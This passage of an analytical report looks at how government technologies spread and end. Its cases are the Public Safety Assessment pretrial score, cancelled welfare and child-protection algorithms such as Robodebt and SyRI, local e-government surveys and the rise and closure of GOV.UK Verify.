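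Most of those places kept the tool. Arizona adopted it statewide in 2017, and Santa Cruz and Mecklenburg were still on the list in 2026. Colorado's trial does not seem to have led to lasting use. When the Media Mobilizing Project, a group critical of risk scores, surveyed the country in 2019 and 2020, 24 Colorado counties used other tools and the other 40 appeared to use none.

The counts of adopters come from different sources and are not fully consistent. *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias* (Novak Jones, 2019) reports the 2018 figure, which came from a foundation spokesman. The critics supplied the second figure, and *A new scientific method for bail reform* (Negussie and Gaddy, 2023) reports the third. The last column counts the places on the 2026 list that had started by the end of the previous year or the year in question.

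| Date of count | Users reported at the time | On the 2026 list, with start year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 40 jurisdictions | 29 by 2018 |
| 2019–20 | 5 states and 59 counties | 59 by 2020 |
| February 2023 | More than 50 jurisdictions | 92 by 2022 |
| July 2026 | 4 states and 148 counties or cities | 152 by 2026 |

The figure for 2023 was probably out of date when it appeared. At least 11 of the 40 users reported in 2018 are missing from the later list. This may be partly because the foundation counted some Arizona courts separately, but some users probably gave up the tool. Polk County, Iowa, for example, began using the PSA in all pretrial hearings in 2018, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Polk County Begins Pretrial Public Safety Assessment*, yet no Iowa county is on the list. APPR does not publish which users have left, so nobody can calculate an abandonment rate from its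 list.

The PSA has spread steadily since 2018, adding about 16 places a year, without the rapid middle stretch of an S-curve. Counting every county in the four states, it now covers about 330 of the roughly 3,100 US counties, or 11 percent. According to the list's population figures, these counties have about 94 million residents, more than a quarter of the US population. The PSA still fell far short of the mark of half of eligible bodies within ten years.

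Pretrial risk scores as a group have spread further than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Media Mobilizing Project and a partner group found them in more than 1,000 counties, about a third of the US total. Some scores are much older than the PSA. Manhattan had already used one for over 50 years. Much of the PSA's growth therefore came from courts that replaced an older score, as Kentucky did with its own and Mecklenburg County did with one from Virginia.

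### Six hundred expressions of interest

In July 2018 the foundation opened the PSA to any court that wanted it, and said that more than 600 jurisdictions had expressed interest. Of the places on the 2026 list, 123 started using it after 2018. If all of them were among the 600, about a fifth of the interested jurisdictions adopted it within eight years.

The true share of interested courts that adopted the PSA is probably lower. California and New Mexico account for 63 of the 123 new users, and in both states a statewide effort helped bring counties in. Harding County, New Mexico, has 657 people and is unlikely to have approached a national foundation on its own. Without those two states, 60 new users remain, or one for every ten expressions of interest. Counting any interested courts that adopted the PSA and later dropped it would raise the share, but there would have to be a great many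 of them for it to reach half.

Expressing interest also took very little effort, since the foundation's announcement of its pilots had invited courts to request more information. A forecaster who assumed that all 600 enquiries would lead to adoption would have overestimated the number of users by a factor of nearly five or more. Michigan officials' expectations of predictive policing also far exceeded its actual use.

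### Why courts took it up and what slowed them

The PSA is free, and the foundation also paid for technical help. Some older tools required staff to interview each defendant, but the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* notes that the PSA uses existing records. The PSA also arrived when many states wanted to rely less on cash bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail because they cannot pay, and its scores gave judges something other than money on which to base a decision.

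The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is free, but it can still be expensive to use. Courts have to connect local, state and national criminal records, train staff, and calculate the scores by computer, because the terms of use forbid scoring by hand. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025) interviewed legal and community figures in seven US counties for *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*. Counties that already had a pretrial services programme, whose staff assess and supervise defendants before trial, were generally more likely to adopt the PSA and had fewer problems with staff and data. Similarly, American cities were more likely to keep nudges that built on letters they already sent.

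Preparation can take years even where officials are willing. Prince William County, one of five pilot communities in Virginia, introduced the PSA in 2024 after two years of study and training (Prince William County, *The County’s Criminal Justice Services to Launch New Public Safety Assessment Tool*, 2024). All five Virginia places on the 2026 list started in 2024, so the pilots had apparently lasted at least two years. Thurston County, Washington, launched the tool as part of a multi-year national project on pretrial reform.

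### What changed in Kentucky and Mecklenburg

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in 2011, two years before it switched to the PSA. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without money bail rose by 13 percent at first, then fell almost to its old level over the next few years. Judges had overridden the scores. The tool recommended immediate release without bail in 90 percent of cases, but judges granted it in 29 percent, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*.

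Mecklenburg County had better results, but the PSA may not have caused them. The research organisation MDRC compared what happened after the county adopted the PSA and other changes in 2014 with what earlier trends predicted. The county detained 63 percent of defendants after arrest, compared with a predicted 73 percent. Court attendance did not change, and new felony charges rose by 1.7 percentage points. The UNC School of Government's *Study*, a summary of that evaluation, notes that most of the change in release conditions happened at a defendant's first hearing, before a magistrate who did not have the score. MDRC's researchers suggested that the PSA had changed the county's culture, so that magistrates became more willing to release people. The other reforms could explain the change equally well, and the evaluation cannot separate their effects from the PSA's.

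It is also hard to isolate the PSA's effect in New Jersey, the tool's best-known success. The state's jail population fell from 15,006 in 2012 to 7,937 in 2019, but New Jersey had also nearly eliminated cash bail, limited how long people could wait for trial, and begun reminding defendants of court dates. Part of the fall came before the state introduced the PSA in 2017.

In 2021 researchers could not reproduce the findings of an early, favourable report, published in 2016, on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Lucas County, Ohio. Their own analysis still found fewer missed court dates and new arrests after the county adopted the PSA. Dozens of other places had started using the tool before anyone published the correction.

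The Media Mobilizing Project and its partner interviewed officials at 38 pretrial agencies and questioned 18 more by email. About two-thirds said they did not track how the risk scores affected their jail populations, and only nine jurisdictions reported a drop in those populations. The interviewers opposed the tools, but officials had little reason to falsely claim they lacked data.

### The reversal and the California vote

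On 7 February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a national reform group that had spent years encouraging courts to adopt risk scores, withdrew its support and wrote, "We were wrong". Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) argues that the scores rest on data shaped by racism in policing and the courts, and so deepen that inequality. It credits successful reforms to a commitment to jailing fewer people, not to the tool. More than 100 civil rights groups had made similar objections in 2018.

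In November 2020, California voted on a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores statewide. The bail industry had paid to put the law to a referendum, and voters rejected it by 56.4 to 43.6 percent, according to the final count in GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). The vote was only partly about scores, since some people presumably voted no to keep cash bail. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the law, for the opposite reason to the bail industry.

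The PSA kept spreading after both events. Of the 152 places on the 2026 list, 93 started using it in 2021 or later, and 24 of those are in California. The state had funded a pretrial pilot programme in its 2019 budget, and the programme's permanent successor was still running in 2025 (Judicial Council of California, 2025). California counties adopted scores with the state's help even after voters had refused to require them statewide. In Utah, a court committee put the institute's argument and a reply to it on the agenda of its yearly review in October 2021 (Utah Courts, 2021), and the state still uses the PSA.

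Some researchers think the critics have misread the evidence. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, by Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, argues that rigorous studies find good accuracy in predicting new crimes, even where groups differ by race. It also argues that scores can reduce detention for both Black and white defendants when judges use them. Several PSA studies support the claim about accuracy. In Kentucky, the tool predicted new arrests equally well for Black and white people. Among people who missed court equally often, Black people had, if anything, lower scores for missed court dates than white people.

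Critics reply that predicting arrests is not the same as predicting crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests perfectly and still overstate the danger Black defendants pose. Accuracy studies cannot determine whether scores have this bias, because they measure success by arrests. They also provide little evidence on whether a score is fairer than a judge's unaided guess, which draws on the same arrest records.

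### Scores that judges override

The PSA's designers intended judges to be able to depart from its scores, so an override does not by itself mean that the tool has failed to spread. A judge may know things that the PSA's nine facts leave out. But widespread overriding can leave a tool with almost no effect. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations up to 66 percent of the time.

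Kentucky has complete breadth, since every county has had the PSA since 2013. Its depth, meaning how much decisions differ from what judges would have decided without a score, is harder to judge. Stevenson's results suggest that the average difference was small within a few years. Yet Albright, who studied Kentucky bail decisions between 2011 and 2013, found that judges' decisions changed when the recommendations attached to the predictions changed, even though the predictions stayed the same. Judges therefore seem to respond to the recommendation as well as to the score. In PSA courts, local officials write the table that converts scores into recommendations, so the same tool could affect decisions much more in one county than in another.

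A prediction in 2013 that more courts would obtain the PSA would have been right, but evidence from Kentucky gives little support to a prediction that it would empty the jails. This gap between adoption and effect is easy to miss because the PSA is free. Plainfield's police also ignored their crime forecasts, but they were paying for them and eventually cancelled, whereas a court that ignores the PSA has no yearly bill to make it reconsider.

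## Welfare and child-protection scoring: why systems were cancelled

Judges can ignore a pretrial score they disagree with, but in some welfare systems a computer's finding stood unless the person affected disproved it. Governments have cancelled several of these systems, along with tools that score families for the risk of child abuse. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled.

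### What ended the 61 systems

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, searched for systems between February and September 2020. They asked researchers and campaign groups in each country for examples and ran keyword searches of news stories, government documents and other websites. Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law, 12 detected welfare or benefit fraud and 5 were in child protection.

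Of the systems that ended, 31 had gone into use, 9 ended after a pilot and 3 ended during development. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on police facial recognition. Excluding those 18, 72 percent of the systems were already in use when they ended. Failed pilots leave fewer records, so this does not mean pilots are safer than full deployments. Of the 31 systems that ended after going into use, 17 had drawn critical or investigative press coverage.

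Most of the systems had more than one reason for ending, so the counts below add up to 147.

| Reason recorded | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials doubted that it worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
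| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Doubts about whether the system worked were the most common reason for cancellation, as they were for the police departments that cancelled crime-forecasting contracts. The table omits cost because Redden and colleagues did not count it separately. Cost may be included under procurement or doubts about effectiveness, so the table can't show whether it matters less here than it did for small towns with body cameras. Nine of the 19 cases listed under "legal action" were city councils voting for bans. The other ten were legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was still undecided, and one ended when the government withdrew the system before a hearing.

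Redden and colleagues listed 61 cancelled systems in five regions, but the list cannot give an abandonment rate because they could not count the systems still running. Most governments did not publish registers of them. If the five regions had 200 such systems in total, the cancellations would be about 30 percent of them, and if they had 6,000, about 1 percent. Some governments now publish AI inventories, from which a retirement rate can be calculated. Without data on surviving systems, the list also cannot show which factors make cancellation more likely. Critical media investigations preceded 39 percent of the cancellations, but nobody knows how many systems survived similar coverage.

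### Robodebt's pilot and national rollout

Australia's welfare agency had long checked benefit recipients' reported earnings against tax records. It found about 300,000 possible mismatches a year but could investigate only about 20,000, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The scheme later known as Robodebt was meant to clear the backlog by automating the work.

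According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system averaged a person's yearly income over the 26 fortnights in the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. For example, someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spent the other half on benefits with no earnings, had a yearly income of A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would infer that the person had failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person then had to prove otherwise or repay part of the benefit.

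The Robodebt pilot began in early 2015, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and a Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reports that the pilot covered 1,000 people and that 58 percent of those sent a letter did not respond. In a May 2015 email, an official took their silence to mean that they were "satisfied with the information in the letter". He later admitted that some might never have received it. The department planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times the previous yearly number. If 58 percent of those letters had also gone unanswered, the department would have decided about 450,000 cases on averaged income.

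In the next, much larger stage, which began in July 2015, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 mismatches. Glenn pointed out that, unlike in the automated system that followed, everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer and the cases were generally the ones most likely to be real debts. The department put 1,000 cases through the online system in July 2016 and began the full rollout in September. People now had to find old payslips and enter the figures themselves, and the first letters did not give the compliance team's phone number. One woman's debt of A$4,386 fell to A$508 after staff reassessed it by hand.

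### Why Robodebt ended

Robodebt was unlawful from the start, and some officials had reason to suspect this before the pilot. In 2014, staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The welfare agency paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it was operating within the law.

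In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because their key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

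Robodebt's prospects would have looked good in the spring of 2017, because it had completed a pilot, rolled out nationally and received a favourable independent review. Two and a half years later, Australia's Solicitor-General advised that its income averaging broke the law. The scheme stopped in November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, and the Federal Court found it unlawful around the same time. The New Daily (2023) reported that by then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

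On 23 June 2026 Australia's Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in robodebt compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Repayments and compensation total A$2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025).

The chance that a government will still be using a piloted tool ten years later is the chance that it rolls the tool out multiplied by the chance that the tool then survives. If 60 percent of pilots led to a rollout and half of those tools survived, governments would still be using 30 percent. Robodebt's pilot was a good guide to rollout, since full rollout began less than two years after the trial did, but it was no guide to survival. The trial measured replies to letters, so it could not show whether the letters were legal, and the people who could have answered that question did not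 tell the ministers.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Redden and colleagues report that the agency kept using it for two years despite known problems, and stopped automated fraud assessments in 2015, the year Australia began its pilot. A federal lawsuit and pressure from the federal government helped end the assessments. In both Michigan and Australia, people had to prove their innocence.

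### SyRI, a law that few cities used

The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") was also made official after trials, but it never became widespread. Public bodies such as cities, the tax office and benefit agencies could jointly ask the social affairs minister to link their records on work, tax, property, housing and other matters. SyRI used the linked data to produce a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating for fraud. The government did not notify these people, though they could ask whether a report existed.

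The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces SyRI's method to earlier data-matching projects. One, in 2005, compared water use with the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities, presumably to find people who did not live where they claimed. The data protection authority criticised it, and investigators moved the work into a more secure system. Between 2008 and 2014, Dutch anti-fraud teams ran 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its predecessors.

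A law authorised SyRI from January 2014, but use fell afterwards. Five SyRI projects started between 2015 and the court's ruling in February 2020, about one a year, compared with about three a year before. Four of the five were in neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, nearby Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. Someone forecasting from the early projects would have been right until 2020 to expect a permanent system, but wrong to expect it to spread to most Dutch cities.

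Civil society groups and two private citizens sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. According to Privacy First, one of the groups, several municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case. The court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law violated the right to private life. It weighed the aim of fighting fraud against the intrusion on privacy and found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

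The judges ruled against the SyRI law "in its current form", which left room for a better one, much as the British appeal ruling on facial recognition let police rewrite their rules. The ruling did not depend on how well SyRI found fraud, so a pilot that measured only how much fraud it found would not have shown why the system ended.

### Allegheny County's tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in child protection since August 2016, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. When someone reports suspected neglect or abuse, county staff decide whether to investigate. The software gives the report a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a judge will remove a child from the home within two years.

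The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool drew on nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 pieces of data about each (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Under current rules, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, and not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least 7. Supervisors can override either default. The investigator never sees the score, so it cannot affect the later decision to remove a child.

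County staff use the score but don't always follow it. Chouldechova and colleagues found in 2018 that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations the tool had marked as mandatory. In the tool's first year, a fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions matched the correct scores, which staff had not seen, more closely than the faulty ones, evidently because staff had other good information. But some staff told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool and did not know how it worked.

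The main dispute is about race. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the tool had at first marked a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. The county replied that this was "hypothetical", because staff can always override the tool. It also cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared actual decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. Among the reports with the highest scores, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The tool can flag too many Black children and still be less unequal than the staff were without it. The before-and-after comparison is more useful for deciding whether to keep the tool, though the county has an interest in a favourable answer.

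### Oregon's copy

Oregon introduced a similar tool in 2018. It used only the state's own child-welfare records and included a "fairness correction" meant to reduce racial bias. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that Oregon told staff in May 2022, weeks after the Associated Press published a review of the Allegheny tool, that it would stop using its own tool at the end of June. The state said it wanted to reduce disparities in who was investigated. A spokesman said officials had long been considering the change, but refused to give details of any disparities.

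Oregon switched to Structured Decision Making, a questionnaire that staff fill in by hand. About two-thirds of American states use some version of it. A survey asking whether states had a risk assessment tool would have counted Oregon both before and after the switch, even though the state had abandoned predictive software.

Accuracy probably does not explain the switch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a Californian comparison of a predictive model with the questionnaire. Of the children whom the model rated as very high risk, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the questionnaire rated the same way. But one of the researchers had also helped to build Allegheny's tool, and the agency partly decides which children enter foster care. In Britain, a research centre for children's social care tested several predictive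 models and found no evidence that they worked well.

Ho and Burke also give an unusually full account of Oregon's plans for five algorithms. Besides the screening tool, Oregon piloted an algorithm to help decide when foster children could go home, but paused it months before the 2022 announcement because of inadequate data. It considered three more and built none of them. Only the screening tool went into regular use, and by July 2022 Oregon was using none of the five. Allegheny's tool may have lasted partly because the county already had a large data warehouse combining records from several services before it built the tool.

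### Copies and revivals elsewhere

By April 2024, several states and counties were using similar tools, including Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado. But at the ten-year mark in August 2026, far fewer than half of America's child-protection agencies were using them. The heuristic would have correctly predicted that other places would copy Allegheny, but overestimated how many.

Los Angeles County also revived risk scoring. Redden and colleagues report that it had piloted a company's system and rejected it because officials could not see how each factor affected a family's score. A different supplier could meet that objection by disclosing its formula, and by 2024 the county was using a tool similar to Allegheny's. New Zealand's government dropped its plans for a child-abuse model in 2015 after critics raised concerns about using one at all, which would be harder to address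 with better software.

Even where agencies keep the scores, the scores may change few decisions. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on a family's past and had no information about its present circumstances. They rarely changed their decisions to match the score. They did not object to the software on principle, so an agency could keep it for years without much resistance or effect.

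## Online government services: wide adoption, slow depth

As with child-protection scores, there is a gap between having online government services and using them, documented since the 1990s. American local governments acquired websites about as fast as Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn, but most needed at least another decade before residents could pay a tax bill or apply for a permit online.

### How fast websites spread

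In autumn 2000 the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, sent a survey to 3,749 American cities and counties, most of them cities with more than 10,000 people. *Is Your Local Government Plugged In?* (Norris, Fletcher and Holden, 2001) reports that 1,881 replied and 83 percent of those had a website. The survey also asked how old each site was, which makes it possible to estimate how many had websites in earlier years.

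| Autumn of | Estimated share with a website |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4% |
| 1996 | 13% |
| 1997 | 26% |
| 1998 | 48% |
| 1999 | 71% |
| 2000 | 83% |

These estimates assume that the 1,173 governments that reported their website's age were typical, and that no government had closed its site. The log-odds of having a website rose by about 0.97 a year, compared with roughly 1 for hybrid corn in Iowa and 0.27 for body cameras in sheriffs' offices. Anyone who expected most other places to follow the few municipalities with websites in 1995 was right within about three years.

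A basic website was cheap and needed few staff. More than half of the governments in the survey had budgeted less than $10,000 that year for all their electronic services, and most web managers did the job alongside another one. By the time of ICMA's *Electronic Government 2011*, 97 percent had a site.

### The stage models

Around 2000, researchers expected the simple website to be the start of a sequence. Layne and Lee (2001) proposed a well-known version in *Developing fully functional E-government*, a "stages of growth" model with four steps:

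1. **Catalogue.** A government posts information and forms to download.
2. **Transaction.** Residents can pay, apply or register online.
3. **Vertical integration.** Local systems connect to state and national systems that do the same job, so that a licence issued by a city might also appear in the state's records.
4. **Horizontal integration.** Systems for different jobs connect, so that residents can deal with several departments in one place.

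In this model, a catalogue site is an early form of an integrated one, so it works as a forecast as well as a classification. Irani, Al-Sebie and Elliman, in *Transaction Stage of e-Government Systems*, found that every model of this kind includes a transaction stage, and thought that a significant number of projects failed at that stage.

### What the surveys found

ICMA repeated its survey often enough to test the forecast. The table combines the 2000 and 2011 results with those of ICMA's *Electronic Government 2002*, *Electronic Government 2004* and *2017 Government Technology Solutions Survey*. The last four columns give the share of governments that offered each service online.

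| Year | Response rate | Website | Tax payment | Utility bills | Permit applications | Business licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% | 83% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 2002 | 53% | 74% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2004 | 43% | 91% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 6% |
| 2011 | 30% | 97% | 36% | 53% | 34% | 22% |
| 2017 | 13% | not asked | 72% | 55% | 60% | 38% |

The surveys covered different sets of places. The 2002 and 2004 surveys included towns with as few as 2,500 people, which explains the apparent fall in websites in 2002. The 2017 survey went only to cities with at least 75,000 people and counties with at least 50,000, and just 190 replied. The 2000 figures for services count a government that skipped the question as not offering the service.

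Even so, websites spread faster than online services. Half of local governments had a website by about the end of 1998, but in 2011 utility bills were the only one of the four services that at least half offered online. In 2017, fewer than half offered business licences online, even among large governments.

Norris and Moon (2005), in *Advancing E-Government at the Grassroots*, compared the first two surveys and concluded that websites were spreading rapidly, but transactions and integration much more slowly. Coursey and Norris (2008) added the 2004 survey and tested the stage models. They found that local governments offered mostly information online, with a few transactions and almost nothing from the later stages. They concluded that the models neither described nor predicted what American local governments did.

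In 2011 ICMA also asked governments to rate their sites from 1 (one-way communication) to 5 (mostly interactive). Only 4 percent chose 5, and 54 percent chose 1 or 2. Norris and Christopher Reddick, who ran the survey with ICMA, saw incremental change rather than the transformation early writers had predicted. They expected the one-way pattern to last for the foreseeable future, according to UMBC, Norris's university.

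That expectation may have been too pessimistic, since most of the large governments that replied in 2017 collected taxes and fines online. But large governments had always been ahead, and the few that replied were probably more interested in technology than the rest. The stage models seem to have predicted correctly that governments would offer online transactions, though they were badly wrong about how soon. None of the five surveys counted how many governments had reached the two integration stages.

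Progress was also slow outside the United States. *Local e-Government Transformation*, a comparison of local governments in Australia, Germany and New Zealand, found that officials saw online services as a supplement to traditional ones and reported only incremental improvements.

Running online and offline services side by side helps to explain the delay. In 2004, 95 percent of American local governments with online services kept a paper or in-person option for most of them, so a new online service usually added work before it saved any. A third said that going online had increased the demands on staff, and 2 percent said it had let them employ fewer people. The two most common obstacles in the survey were lack of money and lack of technical staff. Unlike a web page of council minutes, an online tax payment needs a secure payment system and a link to the billing records.

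### Plans that did not come true

Local governments kept expecting to offer online transactions soon. In 2002, 9 percent of those that answered the question took permit applications online, and 75 percent planned to. Two years later, the figures were 10 percent and 72 percent. The two surveys covered places of the same size, so a change in the sample cannot explain much of the slow progress.

Norris and Moon also compared stated plans with what followed. Rocheleau and Wu (2005), in *e-Government and Financial Transactions*, report Norris and Moon's finding that the plans of 2000 implied a 32 percent rise in online payments by 2002, while the actual rise was 6.5 percent. Officials could report a plan without committing to it, just as a court could express interest in the Public Safety Assessment without adopting it, and the officials who filled in the survey may not have controlled the budget.

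### How many residents used the services

A government that offers online tax payment counts as an adopter even if almost nobody pays that way. In 2004, governments that took taxes online estimated that an average of 6.6 percent of their residents and businesses used the service. Only 8.6 percent of governments offered it. If all places were the same size, the share of people paying local taxes online would have been:

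0.086 × 0.066 ≈ 0.006

That is about one person in 175, nine years after 1995. In the same survey 91 percent of governments had a website.

By these figures, the same early websites confirm one version of the heuristic and refute another. A 1995 prediction that most local governments would be online within ten years came true years early, but a prediction that most residents would do their business with local government online by then was wrong by a factor of perhaps a hundred. Both predictions could have been based on the same pilots, and a headline about the spread of online government would have seemed to support both.

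Use grew where governments made it easy. Arizona began registering cars online in 1997 for a $6.95 fee, and about 2 percent of drivers used the service in its first year. The state then dropped the fee, and the share rose to about 20 percent by 2002 and 25.5 percent in early 2005. Arizona was one of the better cases, yet a Massachusetts planning document assumed that 35 percent of citizens would use that state's online services by the fifth year.

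Rates also varied enormously between services. Texas reported in 2002 that its site handled 72 percent of requests for driver records but only 0.2 percent of Dallas water bill payments. The Texas authority thought marketing explained part of the difference. Rocheleau and Wu gathered rates for 58 services from 45 governments and found that fees reduced use, while population size made no significant difference. Governments with successful services were probably more willing to share their numbers, so typical use may have been lower than reported.

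### Heeks's failure estimate

People who doubt government technology often cite a much starker estimate from Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester. In 2003, he estimated that 35 percent of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 percent partial failures and 15 percent successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes his definitions. In a total failure, the government never put the system into use or abandoned it immediately. In a partial failure, the project missed major goals or had significant undesirable results. In a success, most of the groups involved achieved their main goals without significant undesirable results.

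The percentages are one expert's round-number estimates, and no register of such projects existed from which to draw a proper sample. The middle category is also so broad that it would include even a useful system with one serious side effect.

The labels can also change over time. In *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, the University of Manchester's Development Informatics Group classed the British National Health Service's £12.4 billion computer programme as a partial failure, but added that people might call it a success three, five or ten years later.

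The figure has spread anyway, and repetition can make a single estimate look like several independent findings. Governance Now, an Indian magazine, attributed the same three percentages to "a World Bank study", and other versions omit the restriction to developing countries.

Heeks's qualitative argument is more useful than his percentages. *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* traces failure to the gap between what a project's design assumes and the conditions in the office that has to use it. Its definitions of success and failure also separate breadth from depth. If the percentages were right, 65 percent of projects would have got past immediate abandonment, which is the share a survey of working systems would find, but only 15 percent would have done what their sponsors wanted.

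### GOV.UK Verify

Verify, Britain's attempt at a single online identity check, is better documented. It was meant to let people prove who they were once and then use any government service. Users picked a company, such as Barclays or the Post Office, which checked their details against passport, driving licence and credit records. The Government Digital Service, the central team that built Verify, began public trials with a few services in October 2014. The forecasts below, and Verify's results by early 2019, come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019).

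| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by March 2018 |
| Sign-up attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% in February 2019 |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million (revised estimate) |

The platform worked as specified. In 2017 the government's own project reviewers called it "an innovative technical success" but said it was not producing its promised benefits, because those depended on very large numbers of users.

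Departments could choose not to use Verify because central government did not make it compulsory early on. The tax authority, HMRC, offered Verify alongside its own login system, Government Gateway, partly because Verify could not handle businesses or accountants acting for clients. Only about 4 percent of HMRC's customers used Verify. The work and pensions department had planned to use it for 90 percent of people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but 70 percent of claimants tried to sign up and only 38 percent could prove their identity that way. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on checking identities by hand.

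The first warning came during the trial. The Rural Payments Agency, which pays farm subsidies, started using Verify in 2014, but farmers found it difficult and the agency went back to its old registration process. In 2019, 85 percent of its customers were still using this stopgap.

The Cabinet Office invoiced seven departments and agencies, but only HMRC paid. One of the other six had no record of its invoices because they had gone to the wrong address.

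The number of services forecast to join GOV.UK Verify fell from 100 in the 2014 business case to 50 in the 2015 one and 46 in the one after that. In October 2018, after more than 20 reviews, the government announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020, but it kept the system running for three years beyond that date. By spring 2022, Universal Credit, the state pension service and HMRC's personal tax services had moved elsewhere, leaving five services, according to Civil Service World's *Leader appointed and £4.1m allocated to retire GOV.UK Verify*. The last one left on 30 March 2023, a minister told Parliament (2023).

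Over its lifetime, Verify checked the identities of 10 million people for 27 services, according to the Government Digital Service (2023). That was 59 percent of the 46 services forecast in 2016 but only 27 percent of the 100 forecast in 2014, so whether Verify counts as a success depends on which forecast is used. Its users made 18.6 million transactions, an average of fewer than two each, although the login was supposed to save them from proving their identity repeatedly. The government later estimated that Verify had produced benefits of £485 million against costs of £233 million, although the National Audit Office had been unable to reproduce the earlier benefit figures.

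Aldane (2023), in *UK government officially shuts down beleaguered Verify ID service*, lists departments' decisions to build their own systems among the causes of Verify's closure. The government replaced Verify with GOV.UK One Login, which it built itself. One Login entered testing in summer 2022 and served 50 services by November 2024 (Government Digital Service, 2024).

HMRC took longer to start using One Login. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login for HMRC* (2026) reports that, after three years of joint work, HMRC has sent some first-time users to One Login since February 2026. A 2014 prediction that British departments would come to share one login may yet prove right, as a similar prediction about live facial recognition did after Tampa, but it would have been wrong about the product and the date.

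### Estonia's digital identity

In 2002 Estonia began issuing an identity card with a chip that lets the holder log in and sign documents online, and made the card compulsory for residents. The state checked people's identities when it issued the card, so nobody needed a credit history to get one. Banks accepted it as well as government offices, so people had reasons to use it more often than for a yearly tax return. Britain let departments and citizens decide whether to use Verify, and they could stay with large older systems like Government Gateway. Estonia had less to replace, since it had only about 1.3 million people and had rebuilt its state after 1991.

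The ID card spread widely because it was compulsory, but people took a long time to use it for everything it allowed. Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005, when about 2 percent of voters did so. The share did not pass half until the parliamentary election of 2023.

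## AI inventories: how many pilots become working systems

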